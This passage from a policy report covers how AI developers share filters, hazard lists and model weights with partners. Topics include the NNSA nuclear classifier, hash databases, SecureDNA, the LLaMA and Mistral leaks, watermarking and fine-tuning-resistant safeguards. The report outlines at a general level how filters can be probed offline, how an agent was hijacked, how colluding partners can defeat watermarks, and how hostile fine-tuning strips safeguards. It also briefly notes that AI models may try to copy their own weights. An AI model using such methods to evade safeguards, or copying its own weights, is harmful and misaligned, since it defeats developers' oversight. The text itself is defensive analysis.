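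A contract is the cheapest option, and Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and no-logging systems have long kept outside evaluators' questions confidential. Contracts protect less well against accidents. For example, an engineer might turn on logging to investigate a crash, and a later training run might include the logged questions.

A visit protects the weights well but the questions less so, because the visitors must type them into the developer's computers. To protect the questions better, the developer's staff could instead bring the weights to the institute, load them on a computer with no network connection, watch the test, and take the drives away afterwards. This avoids the code review but requires a computer large enough to run the model.

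A third party has to be independent and protect both sides' secrets, which make it an attractive target for thieves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and AI companies, and potential conflicts of interest. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports, for example, that AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Rival states would find it even harder to agree on an inspector, which is one of Petrie and colleagues' main reasons for wanting hardware to do the job.

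### Fixed question sets and exploratory work

Double-blind evaluation works best with a fixed set of questions and a fixed scoring method. The two sides can review the code once and reuse it for later models if it doesn't change. Secrecy prevents cheating on the test, but the score may still be a poor guide to what happens outside it. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of the test.

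The method works poorly for exploratory testing, because a tester looking for ways around a safeguard may change the code after every attempt. If each change needed another 27 minutes of discussion, 20 attempts would take nine hours of discussion. The two sides could avoid this for ordinary conversation by approving a general program that accepts any question the tester types. But a tester who wants to fine-tune the model or examine its internal numbers in a new way would still need new code.

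AI agents are also difficult to test in an enclave, because an agent may need to browse the web or use other computers, while the enclave has to block outgoing connections to keep its contents secret. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could make tests of advanced hacking abilities safer, since it would stop at once if the model altered its own weights or environment. This would require checks throughout the test, but NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a single check at start-up, which would miss a later change.

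Some of the most useful government tests depended on openness between the two sides. The law firm Burges Salmon says CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI released fixes within one business day. OpenAI needed CAISI to show it how the attack worked, but a double-blind test would by default have kept the successful inputs from the company.

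## How are safety filters and hazardous data shared without spreading the hazard?

An institute needs a private test set for only a few hours, so the test set can stay inside an enclave. A safety filter, however, has to check every message a model receives, and a firm that makes DNA has to check every order against a hazard list. Much of this checking happens on machines that the owner of the filter or list doesn't control.

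### What a copy of a filter gives away

Anyone who can run a filter model can find out what it blocks, even though its weights don't contain a readable list of forbidden topics. They can submit two nearly identical questions about a poison, and if the filter blocks only one, the difference between the questions points to a detail that the filter's makers considered important. If the makers relied on secret knowledge, that detail may be secret.

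A private copy also removes the limit on attempts. Suppose one rewording in 10,000 gets a certain question past the filter, and the developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests. An attacker who uses the developer's interface has about a 0.2% chance of success per account. With a private copy that checks 100 requests per second, the attacker needs 100 seconds on average, and the developer sees none of the attempts. The successful wording could still fail against the real service, because the service may use a newer filter or the main model may refuse to answer.

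Descriptions of a filter are sensitive for the same reasons. Anthropic removed material from the public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), including information that could help attackers. It gave government testers at CAISI and the UK's AISI much more: the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, and a detailed content policy with specific prohibited requests. An intruder who stole those documents would have a head start on evading the filter, even without its weights.

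### Filter models that anyone can download

Some developers publish filter models anyway. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are available for download. A small company can run one on its own computers without building a filter or sending its users' messages to another company. Outside researchers can look for faults, and a site can adapt its copy to a language or subject that the original handles badly.

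Publishing a safety filter does little harm when it covers subjects that everyone knows about. Users don't learn anything dangerous from a filter for threats or hate speech, but they might from one trained to recognise steps in building a nuclear weapon.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard partly avoids this problem by keeping the rules out of the weights. The organisation that runs the model writes a policy. The model reads the policy with each message and decides whether the message breaks it, so the weights can be public while the policy stays private. An attacker can still download the model, guess the policy and practise getting messages past the model using that guess.

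A site that uses a public filter can add a private one behind it. Suppose an attacker finds 100 wordings that pass the public filter, and the private filter catches 90 of them. The attacker has to send the wordings to the live service to find out which ten work, and every blocked attempt gives the site a chance to notice the attack.

### Building the nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had to build their nuclear classifier without sharing everything they knew, because NNSA could not release classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

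NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, according to Anthropic. They then gave the company a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate harmful and harmless artificial ones, more than 300 in total according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each score matched the correct label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. This method lets the agency tell a developer that a score is wrong without giving the classified reason, and no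 real user's conversation has to leave the company.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it labelled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign.

All the mistakes were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so these percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8% divided by 5.2%). In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts, 11 of which the classifier missed, and 81 harmless ones. A perfect result on 81 harmless prompts is fairly weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless conversations, because one that wrongly flags 3.6% of them would still have about a 5% chance of getting that result.

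Even a small rate of false alarms matters because most people who ask about nuclear subjects have harmless reasons. Suppose 100,000 nuclear conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier catches about 95 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 999 harmless conversations, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude traffic. Events in the Middle East had prompted more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news.

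The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is more realistic than a test with prompts written for the classifier, but Anthropic does not report how many of the testers' prompts the classifier caught or missed.

### Other developers and the nuclear classifier

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. It said it was making "these resources" available so that others could build similar safeguards, but didn't specify whether they included the classifier. Another developer could instead get indicators from the NNSA and train its own classifier, which would avoid creating another copy of Anthropic's.

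The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's classifier, but doesn't report that any other developer has adopted it. The forum describes secrecy as a significant barrier for AI companies. Without realistic information about threats, they struggle to design tests and to decide which results should worry them.

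The forum's 2025 workshops with nuclear experts avoided the most secret information by focusing on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The update argues that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, and that it can be hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is dangerous by itself. If so, a filter for questions about nuclear physics would do little against these threats, and better locks and computer security at nuclear sites might help more.

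A political dispute has since put the original partnership in doubt. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (PBS, 2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

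The review's effect on the classifier does not appear to be public. If the cooperation ended, Anthropic could keep running the classifier, because the file is on its own systems. But it would have no one with access to classified knowledge to update the indicators or check new test prompts.

### Hashes of abuse and terrorist material

Internet companies have a similar problem with images of child sexual abuse. They share hashes so that they can recognise known images without sending one another copies. According to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), nobody can recreate the original material from the hashes its members share.

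Ordinary hashes find only exact copies, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same after small edits. Suppose the toy file 3142 is an image of four dots, and each digit is a dot's brightness. The average brightness is 2.5. A simple perceptual hash writes 1 for each dot brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives 1010. If someone brightens every dot by one, the file becomes 4253 and its ordinary hash changes from 25 to 35, but its perceptual hash is still 1010. However, an unrelated image, such as 9182, can have the same perceptual hash.

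In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a platform with several lists. Companies contribute entries to an industry list, which they share with one another, according to World Childhood Foundation's *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*. NCMEC adds an image to its own list only after three reviews, according to its *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*. Companies choose whether to use NCMEC's list.

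The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation independent of government and police, checks and grades its own entries. *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* describes how the IWF shared one type of its hashes through NCMEC's platform, which then contained more than 3.5 million hashes. The IWF also continued to supply its members directly.

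NCMEC sets each member's access to each list as read-only or read/write. A member with write access can add entries and later change or retract them, but can't edit anyone else's. If it disagrees with another member's entry, it can submit feedback with a reason. It can also restrict which members see its entries.

Many members can add entries to NCMEC's platform, but only the member that added an entry can change it. An intruder with one member's password can therefore add entries only in that member's name and retract only that member's entries.

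Members fetch updates by requesting everything that changed between two dates. The response lists new and changed entries, as well as entries their owners have retracted. It also includes the time of the latest change, and the member can start its next request from that time to avoid gaps. If a member's software ignores the retractions, entries retracted as wrong will remain in its copy.

### How one wrong entry spreads

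NCMEC commissioned an audit of its list. Concentrix (2024), a content moderation company, describes it as the first audit of any such list. Between October and December 2023, nine moderators checked 538,922 images and videos against the US legal definition of child pornography. Each item received two independent reviews.

The moderators found 59 exceptions, or about one in 9,100. They judged that 50 did not meet the legal definition. Another five were cartoons or anime, two were damaged videos, and two showed people whom the moderators could not identify as children or adults. NCMEC removed all 59 entries less than five business days after hearing of the findings.

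This is good evidence that a carefully edited list can be accurate. However, the audit covered the material behind NCMEC's own entries, not the lists that companies maintain or the errors that perceptual hashes make in use. The removal time is measured only from when NCMEC learned of the mistakes, some of which may have been on the list for years.

One wrong entry in a shared list can do a lot of damage if it matches a common image. Suppose 30 companies automatically delete everything that matches the list, and the entry matches an innocent photograph that 1,000 users of each company have stored. The companies will delete 30,000 copies. The list's editor only has to retract the entry once, but each company has to restore the deleted photographs itself.

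GIFCT reduces this danger by leaving the response to its members. A new hash doesn't trigger automatic action on another member's platform, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). In GIFCT's example, the other platform sends a match to a human reviewer and then applies its own policy. A member could still automate the decision, and a member that reviews every match has to pay reviewers.

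At the end of 2025, GIFCT had 39 members, and its database held about 2.4 million hashes representing about 408,000 distinct items. Members can comment on whether an entry belongs in the database, but only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback. Most of that feedback was favourable, but it is little evidence that the other 98% belong there.

Old entries can also become impossible to check. Each company keeps the original material for a limited time and then has only a hash, which does not show whether the image was terrorist propaganda or a news photograph. GIFCT lists loss of the original as one reason members may remove an entry.

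Civil-society groups have long worried about such mistakes. In a letter to Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, published by the Association for Progressive Communications, they objected to the growing use of the shared database and warned that removing material could destroy evidence of war crimes. A video has the same hash whether it is posted as propaganda or as evidence.

A block list for an AI model would often have this problem too, because a sentence about a toxin can come from a poisoner or a doctor. A developer that shares such a list would be wise to let sites review disputed matches, at least when a short delay is acceptable.

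### SecureDNA

DNA synthesis firms make physical DNA from sequences that customers send them. To avoid making parts of a dangerous virus, a firm can compare each order with a list of hazards. According to MIT Media Lab, existing methods flag many harmless sequences that resemble dangerous ones, and their databases are public, so adding a newly discovered threat also reveals it to attackers. Customers may also want to keep their orders secret because the sequences are valuable.

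Sharing a list of hazardous DNA sequences as ordinary hashes wouldn't keep the list secret. An attacker could take the published genome of a virus with 10,000 letters, hash its 9,971 overlapping 30-letter pieces, and see which hashes are on the list. The attacker wouldn't have to try every possible 30-letter piece, which would be infeasible because there are about a billion billion. SecureDNA, a free screening system, makes this attack harder by computing the hashes with a secret key that is split among several servers.

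*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) calls the method a distributed oblivious pseudorandom function. "Oblivious" means that the servers help compute a code for a piece of DNA without learning what the piece is. A toy version with two key servers works as follows:

1. The firm's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each into a number. One of these numbers is 2.
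2. The software disguises it with a random number, 5. It raises 2 to the power 5, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 9.
3. It sends 9 to both key servers. The secret key is 7, but one server has only the share 3 and the other only the share 4. The first raises 9 to the power 3, divides by 23 and returns the remainder, 16. The second does the same with the power 4 and returns 6.
4. The software multiplies 16 by 6, divides by 23 and gets the remainder 4. To remove the disguise, it raises 4 to the power 9 and divides by 23 again, which gives 13. With these numbers, the power 9 undoes the power 5.
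5. The software sends 13 to the hazard database, whose entries are codes made with the same key. If 13 is among them, the firm knows that this piece is on the hazard list.

The result, 13, is the remainder when 2 to the power 7 is divided by 23, but no computer had to hold the whole key. The key servers receive only the disguised number, and the firm chooses a new random number each time, so the servers can't work out what the customer ordered. The database receives 13 but can't turn it back into the DNA sequence without the key. The firm learns whether the pieces in its order match, but never receives the list. The real system uses much larger numbers, and a set number of the key servers can answer together, as in threshold signing.

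This method finds only exact matches, because changing one letter of a sequence produces an unrelated code. The list's maintainers therefore have to predict which altered sequences would still be dangerous and include them too. MIT Media Lab's design selects a few essential pieces of each threat, since blocking those is enough, and adds other pieces that should work the same way.

An attacker can still learn about the list by submitting guesses. Someone who sends all 9,971 pieces of the virus through the system will find out which ones match entries on the list. The servers need to limit how many requests each firm can make, which requires identifying the firm behind each request.

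The login protocol in SecureDNA version 1.0.8 should have made both sides prove their identity, but it worked in only one direction, so the key servers and the hazard database could not verify who was connecting to them. This did not break the encryption, but it meant the servers could not reliably enforce a limit for each customer.

A thief who broke into enough key servers and stole a copy of the coded database could test guesses offline without limit, just as someone with a stolen filter could.

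The system also can't stop people who avoid it. According to the *Analysis of the Security Design*, a malicious buyer could get their own synthesis machine for less than $50,000 or order from a laboratory that doesn't screen. SecureDNA's long-term strategy is to push for laws that require screening of every order.

AI developers could borrow the design for lists of exact items, such as web addresses, file hashes or gene sequences. It would be much less useful for ordinary questions, because people can word a request for how to make a poison in countless ways, and a filter model relies on similarities between those wordings that the codes would destroy.

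### Graded access to biological data and models

SecureDNA lets a firm check a sequence against a list it can't read, but researchers who study a pathogen or train a model on data about it need to read the data. Biosecurity researchers have therefore proposed biosecurity data levels, named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to the small part that could most help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

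The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has developed a related approach, called managed access, for AI tools that design or analyse biological material. The developer matches the restrictions to a tool's risks and checks that users have a legitimate purpose. A harmless tool could remain available for download, while a riskier one might run only on the developer's servers for approved researchers.

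These proposals are not binding, so each database operator or developer decides whether to adopt them. They work best if adopted before publication because, as with gated downloads, a stricter rule doesn't affect copies that researchers already have.

A developer can also leave hazardous data out of a model's training. This makes the weights safer to share, because a thief can't get the missing knowledge just by switching off a filter. The Frontier Model Forum calls this approach promising but says its effectiveness is still an open research question. A partner that has the excluded data could also train the model on it later.

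### The designs compared

| Design | Who edits | Who can read | What an intruder at one site learns | How fast a fix reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published filter model | The publisher; anyone can edit their own copy | Everyone | Nothing new about the filter, but possibly the site's private policy | When each site installs the new version, if it does |
| NNSA nuclear classifier | Anthropic, with advice from the NNSA | Anthropic; other access is not public | At Anthropic, possibly the classifier and the indicators | When Anthropic updates its own servers |
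| NCMEC's hash lists | Each contributor, for its own entries | Approved members, within limits that contributors set | Hashes, but not the images behind them | At each member's next request for changes |
| GIFCT's hash database | GIFCT and its members | GIFCT and members that have signed its sharing agreement | Hashes and labels, but not the original material | When each member next queries the database |
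| SecureDNA | The maintainers of the hazard database | Synthesis firms can check orders but not read the list | At a firm, its orders and whether they match; at one key server, one share of the key | At the next check after the central update |
| Graded biological data | The database that publishes the data | Researchers approved for that level | All the data the site has downloaded | At once for new downloads; old copies stay unchanged |

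SecureDNA can apply a fix quickly because every firm consults the same database, but the firms also depend on that database. If it is unavailable for an hour, they have to delay orders or make DNA without this check. A company with its own copy of a hash list can keep checking images during a similar outage, though it may miss the newest entries. An hour's delay matters little for a DNA order that takes days to make, but few people would wait that long for a chatbot's answer, so a filter for live conversations usually needs to run at the partner site.

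## What can be done once a partner holds usable weights?

A filter at a partner site works only if the partner leaves it on. A partner that holds usable weights can run the model without the filter, alter its own copy and pass it on, and the developer can't undo any of this. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, describes the same limits on developers' control over openly published weights.

Signing the weights helps only a little here. Recipients can detect an altered copy only if they check the signature, and someone who downloads a leaked model may not check or may prefer the altered version. If the partner passes on an unaltered copy, the developer's signature is still valid and helps recipients confirm that the leaked model is genuine.

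### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. It approved applicants case by case under a noncommercial licence, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan.

Meta defended its approach and did not deny the leak, though it acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process. It also sent takedown requests, and at least one online copy disappeared. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central host to send a takedown request to.

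Analytics India Magazine claimed that the leaker had accidentally included a personal identifier that Meta used to trace leaks, and that Meta had taken no visible action. Meta did not mention an identifier in its statement to Vice, so the magazine's claim is weak evidence that the copies were marked.

In June 2023 the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA model. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own machines. They thought Meta should have known that the model would spread. They feared fraud and malware, but the actual uses they cited were milder, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also accepted that access to the full model allows research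 and testing that is harder with a closed system.

The leak put researchers who followed the rules at a disadvantage. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a Stanford team had trained a variant of LLaMA called Alpaca and held back the weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. People who had taken the leaked files didn't have to wait for permission. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

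### The Mistral leak of 2024

The French company Mistral had a model leaked through a customer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unknown model on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it used Mistral's prompt format and performed very well. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. He said the leaked file was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2.

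A watermark here is a hidden mark in the model. Mensch didn't explain in his statement what the mark encoded or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. Mistral may have recognised the file in some other way.

Mensch also didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model. He left a comment on its page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". A user wrote in the discussion below, *Might consider attribution*, that people had already converted the weights to another number format several times. If so, the converted files had new hashes, although the model would have behaved almost the same. A mark that identifies a leaked copy therefore has to survive changes that alter every file.

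### Marking each partner's copy

A developer can give every partner a slightly different copy and keep a record of who received which one. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, propose a way to do this without retraining the model for each partner. Their method, PPMoE, works on models that contain many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a component called the router chooses a few experts to do the work. PPMoE hides a partner's code in the router's choices:

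1. The developer decides on a code format. In the standard version, a code has 16 positions with four possible symbols each, which allows more than four billion codes.
2. For each position, the developer invents a secret phrase that ordinary users are very unlikely to type. It also assigns a rarely used expert to each of the four symbols.
3. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each symbol at each position. Each set makes the router choose the assigned expert when the secret phrase appears, and should otherwise leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. The sets are trained in random combinations so that they don't interfere with one another.
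4. For each partner, the developer draws a random code and adds the 16 matching sets of changes to the weights.
5. If a copy leaks, the developer enters the 16 secret phrases, sees which experts the router chooses, and looks up the resulting code.

For example, with a smaller code of three positions and two symbols, 0 and 1, the developer trains six sets of changes and can make eight different copies. In the copy for a partner with the code 011, the first phrase activates the expert for 0, and the second and third phrases activate the experts for 1.

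The developer can also read the code directly from the weights by subtracting the original weights from the leaked ones and calculating which sets of changes explain the difference. If the leaked model is available only through someone else's interface, the developer can send it questions containing the secret phrases and compare its answers with those of marked copies.

Liu and colleagues timed two small models. Training all 64 sets took one to two hours on a single GPU, and making each partner's copy then took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer. A frontier model would take longer, but a developer with twelve partners would still need to train the sets only once.

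### Detection rates and side effects

Liu and colleagues tested PPMoE on five models with up to about 30 billion parameters. With access to the weights, they read every position of every code correctly, even with 10,000 different copies in circulation. Using only the text of a model's answers, they recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 trials, with 128 questions per copy. The test found no mark in any of the unmarked originals.

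They then fine-tuned marked copies for 300 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The router still revealed at least 98% of the positions. In a second test, the person doing the fine-tuning knew how PPMoE works but not the secret phrases, and the developer could still read all the positions. Each step used two examples, so the tests covered only 600, and a partner could easily train for much longer.

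Deleting parts of the model did more damage. When Liu and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, they could recover only 69% to 77% of the positions from the router. They could still read the whole code from the weights, because the changes are in a different part of the model. A developer that can reach the leaked model only through an interface can't read the code from the weights.

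The marks also slightly reduce the model's accuracy. On average, marked copies kept 96.9% of the original's accuracy on four tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading. Some losses were larger, such as one model's programming score, which fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. An institute that tests a marked copy for dangerous abilities could therefore underestimate what the public model can do.

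Marking also makes it harder to check whether two sites have the same model. Each partner's copy has its own hash, so the developer has to sign a separate manifest for each, and two institutes can no longer compare hashes to confirm that they tested the same weights. PPMoE reduces this problem because it leaves the experts and the router unchanged. If the developer stores those in separate files, the institutes can still compare hashes for most of the model.

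### Partners who compare copies

Two partners can try to hide their marks by averaging their copies of the weights. Suppose four partners have the codes 000, 011, 001 and 010. If the first two average their copies, the developer finds a 0 in the first position and an equal mixture of 0 and 1 in the other two. The last two partners would produce the same pattern, so the developer can't tell which pair is responsible.

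In such cases, PPMoE names no one instead of risking a false accusation. Longer codes make these coincidences rarer, while more copies make them more common. The table gives the largest group of partners in which Liu and colleagues identified every member in every trial:

| Length of code (four symbols per position) | Sets of changes to train | 100 copies in circulation | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
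|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions | 32 | 5 partners | 2 partners | None |
| 16 positions | 64 | 20 partners | 8 partners | 5 partners |
| 32 positions | 128 | 64 partners | 16 partners | 8 partners |

A developer with twelve partners would be well within these limits. But the experiment covered only averaging, and only cases where the developer has the combined weights.

Partners can also run their copies side by side. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, mark a model by teaching it unusual but sensible answers to secret questions. If each secret question is taught to only one partner's copy, a group of partners can compare their copies' answers and refuse to respond whenever they differ, so the group's service never gives a marked answer.

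Nasery and colleagues solve this by giving each secret question to a random selection of partners. Suppose the developer has 2,048 secret questions, and each has a 24.3% chance of being included in a given partner's copy. Any three partners will then have about 29 questions in common (2,048 × 0.243³). If those three collude by comparing their copies, the copies will give the same answers to these questions, so the comparison will reveal nothing unusual. An innocent partner's copy will contain only about seven of the 29, so the three that colluded will stand out.

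The protection weakens quickly as the group grows. At the same settings, five partners would have fewer than two secret questions in common. Nasery and colleagues argue that large groups are unlikely because running five copies for every question costs five times as much as running one. The cost may deter a company that wants to sell cheap access to a stolen model, but a government would probably pay it.

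The marks also have to survive further training. In one experiment, the model still gave 77% of its 1,024 secret answers after it was fine-tuned on a standard instruction-following dataset. Nasery and colleagues leave fine-tuning combined with collusion for future work.

Another approach is to make copies of a model useless when combined. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such a method for image generators, in which each copy still works normally by itself. This could prevent some leaks instead of tracing them afterwards, though one partner could still leak its own copy.

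Developers should be cautious about all these results until outsiders have attacked the methods. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent marking schemes and completely bypassed all of them while keeping the models useful. PPMoE is newer, and its detection rates come from its designers.

### Why marks deter leaks but cannot reverse them

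A mark can discourage a partner from leaking a model even if it sometimes fails. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of marking in federated training, points out that partners who combine their copies can't reliably estimate their chance of being caught. An employee considering a leak has the same problem. A penalty in the contract makes the mark a stronger deterrent.

Once a copy is public, the developer can use the mark to identify which partner's copy leaked, stop sending that partner new versions and perhaps claim damages. None of this removes the leaked copy from other people's computers. If a thief runs the model privately, the developer may never be able to check for the mark.

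The mark also identifies only which copy was leaked, not who took it. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights from a careful laboratory, the mark will point to the laboratory. If a thief takes the developer's unmarked original, the stolen weights will carry no mark.

An accused partner could also blame the developer. With PPMoE, the developer can make any partner's copy in seconds, so a leaked copy with the accused partner's code could have come from the developer's own staff. Both sides could sign a record of the delivered file's hash, but that would only prove which copy the partner received. The developer would also need to restrict access to the sets of changes and record every copy it makes.

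### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

To limit the harm a leaked model can do, researchers have proposed dozens of built-in safeguards designed to be difficult to train away. Designers often report that a safeguard withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred steps, according to *TamperBench* (2026).

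The difference in time may not matter much to a determined partner. If each step takes five seconds, 500 steps take about 42 minutes and 10,000 take about 14 hours. Even if the stronger claim is true, a partner with suitable hardware would be delayed by less than a day.

*TamperBench* offers a common set of tests, partly because designers have measured their defences in different ways. It evaluates 21 models under nine kinds of attack and covers harmless as well as hostile fine-tuning. The harmless cases matter because an honest partner may weaken the safeguards by accident when adapting a model to its own language. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that simple attacks can defeat defences against fine-tuning. On this evidence, a developer should assume that anyone who holds the weights can use all of the model's abilities.

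Filtering hazardous material out of the training data would leave a partner fewer dangerous abilities to unlock, though the partner could still supply the missing material in its questions. It is still uncertain how well filtering works. A developer might be able to leave out papers on making a virus more infectious without affecting most users, but it can't easily leave out the programming knowledge that helps people attack computers, because the same knowledge helps them write and defend software.

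### Sending a reduced variant

Hurel and colleagues include "assume breach", or planning as if an intruder will get in, among the principles behind their controls on evaluators' access. It is also a good test for a developer to apply before sending weights. If a public leak of the model would be unacceptable to the developer, it can send a smaller, older or filtered one.

A reduced variant is often enough for developing research methods. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their marks on models far smaller than the largest ones. A team studying how a model stores facts can also start with a small model, but it still has to confirm its findings on the full model, because a larger model may work differently.

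A reduced variant can mislead institutes that measure dangerous abilities. Suppose the full model answers 60 of 100 dangerous questions correctly and a filtered variant answers 5. An institute that receives only the variant would report 5%, and readers might conclude that the full model is safe. These institutes usually want a version with fewer safeguards, which would also do the most harm if it leaked.

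A filtered variant can also be expensive, because a developer that wants to keep the hazardous knowledge in its main model has to train a second model on the filtered data. Few developers would pay to train a second frontier model for a handful of partners, so a smaller filtered model is more realistic.

### Choosing partners with matching security

The developer can instead send the full weights, but only to partners that protect them as well as it does. Anthropic already asks this of the companies that run its models. A partner with the full weights can do almost any research, including experiments that neither side foresaw when they signed the contract.

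The overall risk of theft rises with each partner that holds a copy of the weights, even if every partner is as secure as the developer. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance per year of having its weights stolen. If twelve partners with the same protection also hold copies, and thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft per year rises to about 12%. It would be about 47% if each of the twelve partners had a 5% chance, and about 4% with only three partners at 1% each.

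This approach harms research mainly by excluding people. A national laboratory may meet the standard, but a small university group with a good idea probably won't. The groups that qualify may also depend most on the developer or on a government, so fewer independent researchers would check their conclusions.

### Keeping the weights at home

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers gives the best protection against leaks by partners. Partners can still run many experiments through an interface with deep access, including fine-tuning the model and reading its internal state. The senators' letter to Meta suggested an API or a restricted environment for this reason.

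Researchers lose some independence in return. The developer can refuse a type of experiment or withdraw the model before the work is finished, and researchers who invent a new way to examine the model may have to wait for the developer to support it. NTIA adds that people who run a model on their own machines don't have to share their data with its developer, which matters in fields such as healthcare. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company may not be able to test the model on them.

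A developer can also widen access over time. NTIA describes staged release, in which risks have time to appear at each stage before the next begins. A developer might begin with an interface, send a reduced variant to approved researchers a few months later, and release the full weights once better models have made them less valuable to a thief. If the full release comes two years after launch, researchers who need those weights will be studying a model that most people have stopped using.

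## What do laws, standards and contracts require?

Developers aren't entirely free to choose between sending the full weights, sending a reduced variant and keeping everything on their own servers. European rules require them to protect their weights and to let outsiders test their models. California requires the largest developers to publish how they secure weights. Private contracts cover most details of a transfer.

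### Security duties in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Providers can show they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's security duties are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its lead drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to need.

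A company that signs the Code first names the attackers its security is meant to stop. These have to include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. This is close to RAND's SL3. "Insiders" include AI models that try to copy their own weights. The company also has to consider any other attackers it expects, but the Code doesn't name foreign intelligence services.

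For unreleased weights, the Code then lists these measures:

- a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
- access controls, with an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- encryption in transit and in storage, with the keys in a protected chip
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents
- secure enclaves, where appropriate, to protect weights in use
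- restricted physical access, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices

The company must also check at least every six months which people and programs can access the weights. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The register has to include copies at partner sites. If a developer sends weights to three laboratories and each keeps a working copy and a backup, the register needs six entries. The Code binds the developer but not the laboratories, so the developer needs a contract that requires them to report every copy. The security duties last until the weights are public or securely deleted, so the developer is still responsible for a backup that a partner has forgotten.

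The Code's security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. A developer that sends a partner an old model may therefore have no duty under the Code to protect it.

### Access for evaluators under the same Code

The Code also requires developers to have independent external evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged acceptable, or the developer searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Developers must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal numbers and the version with the fewest safeguards.

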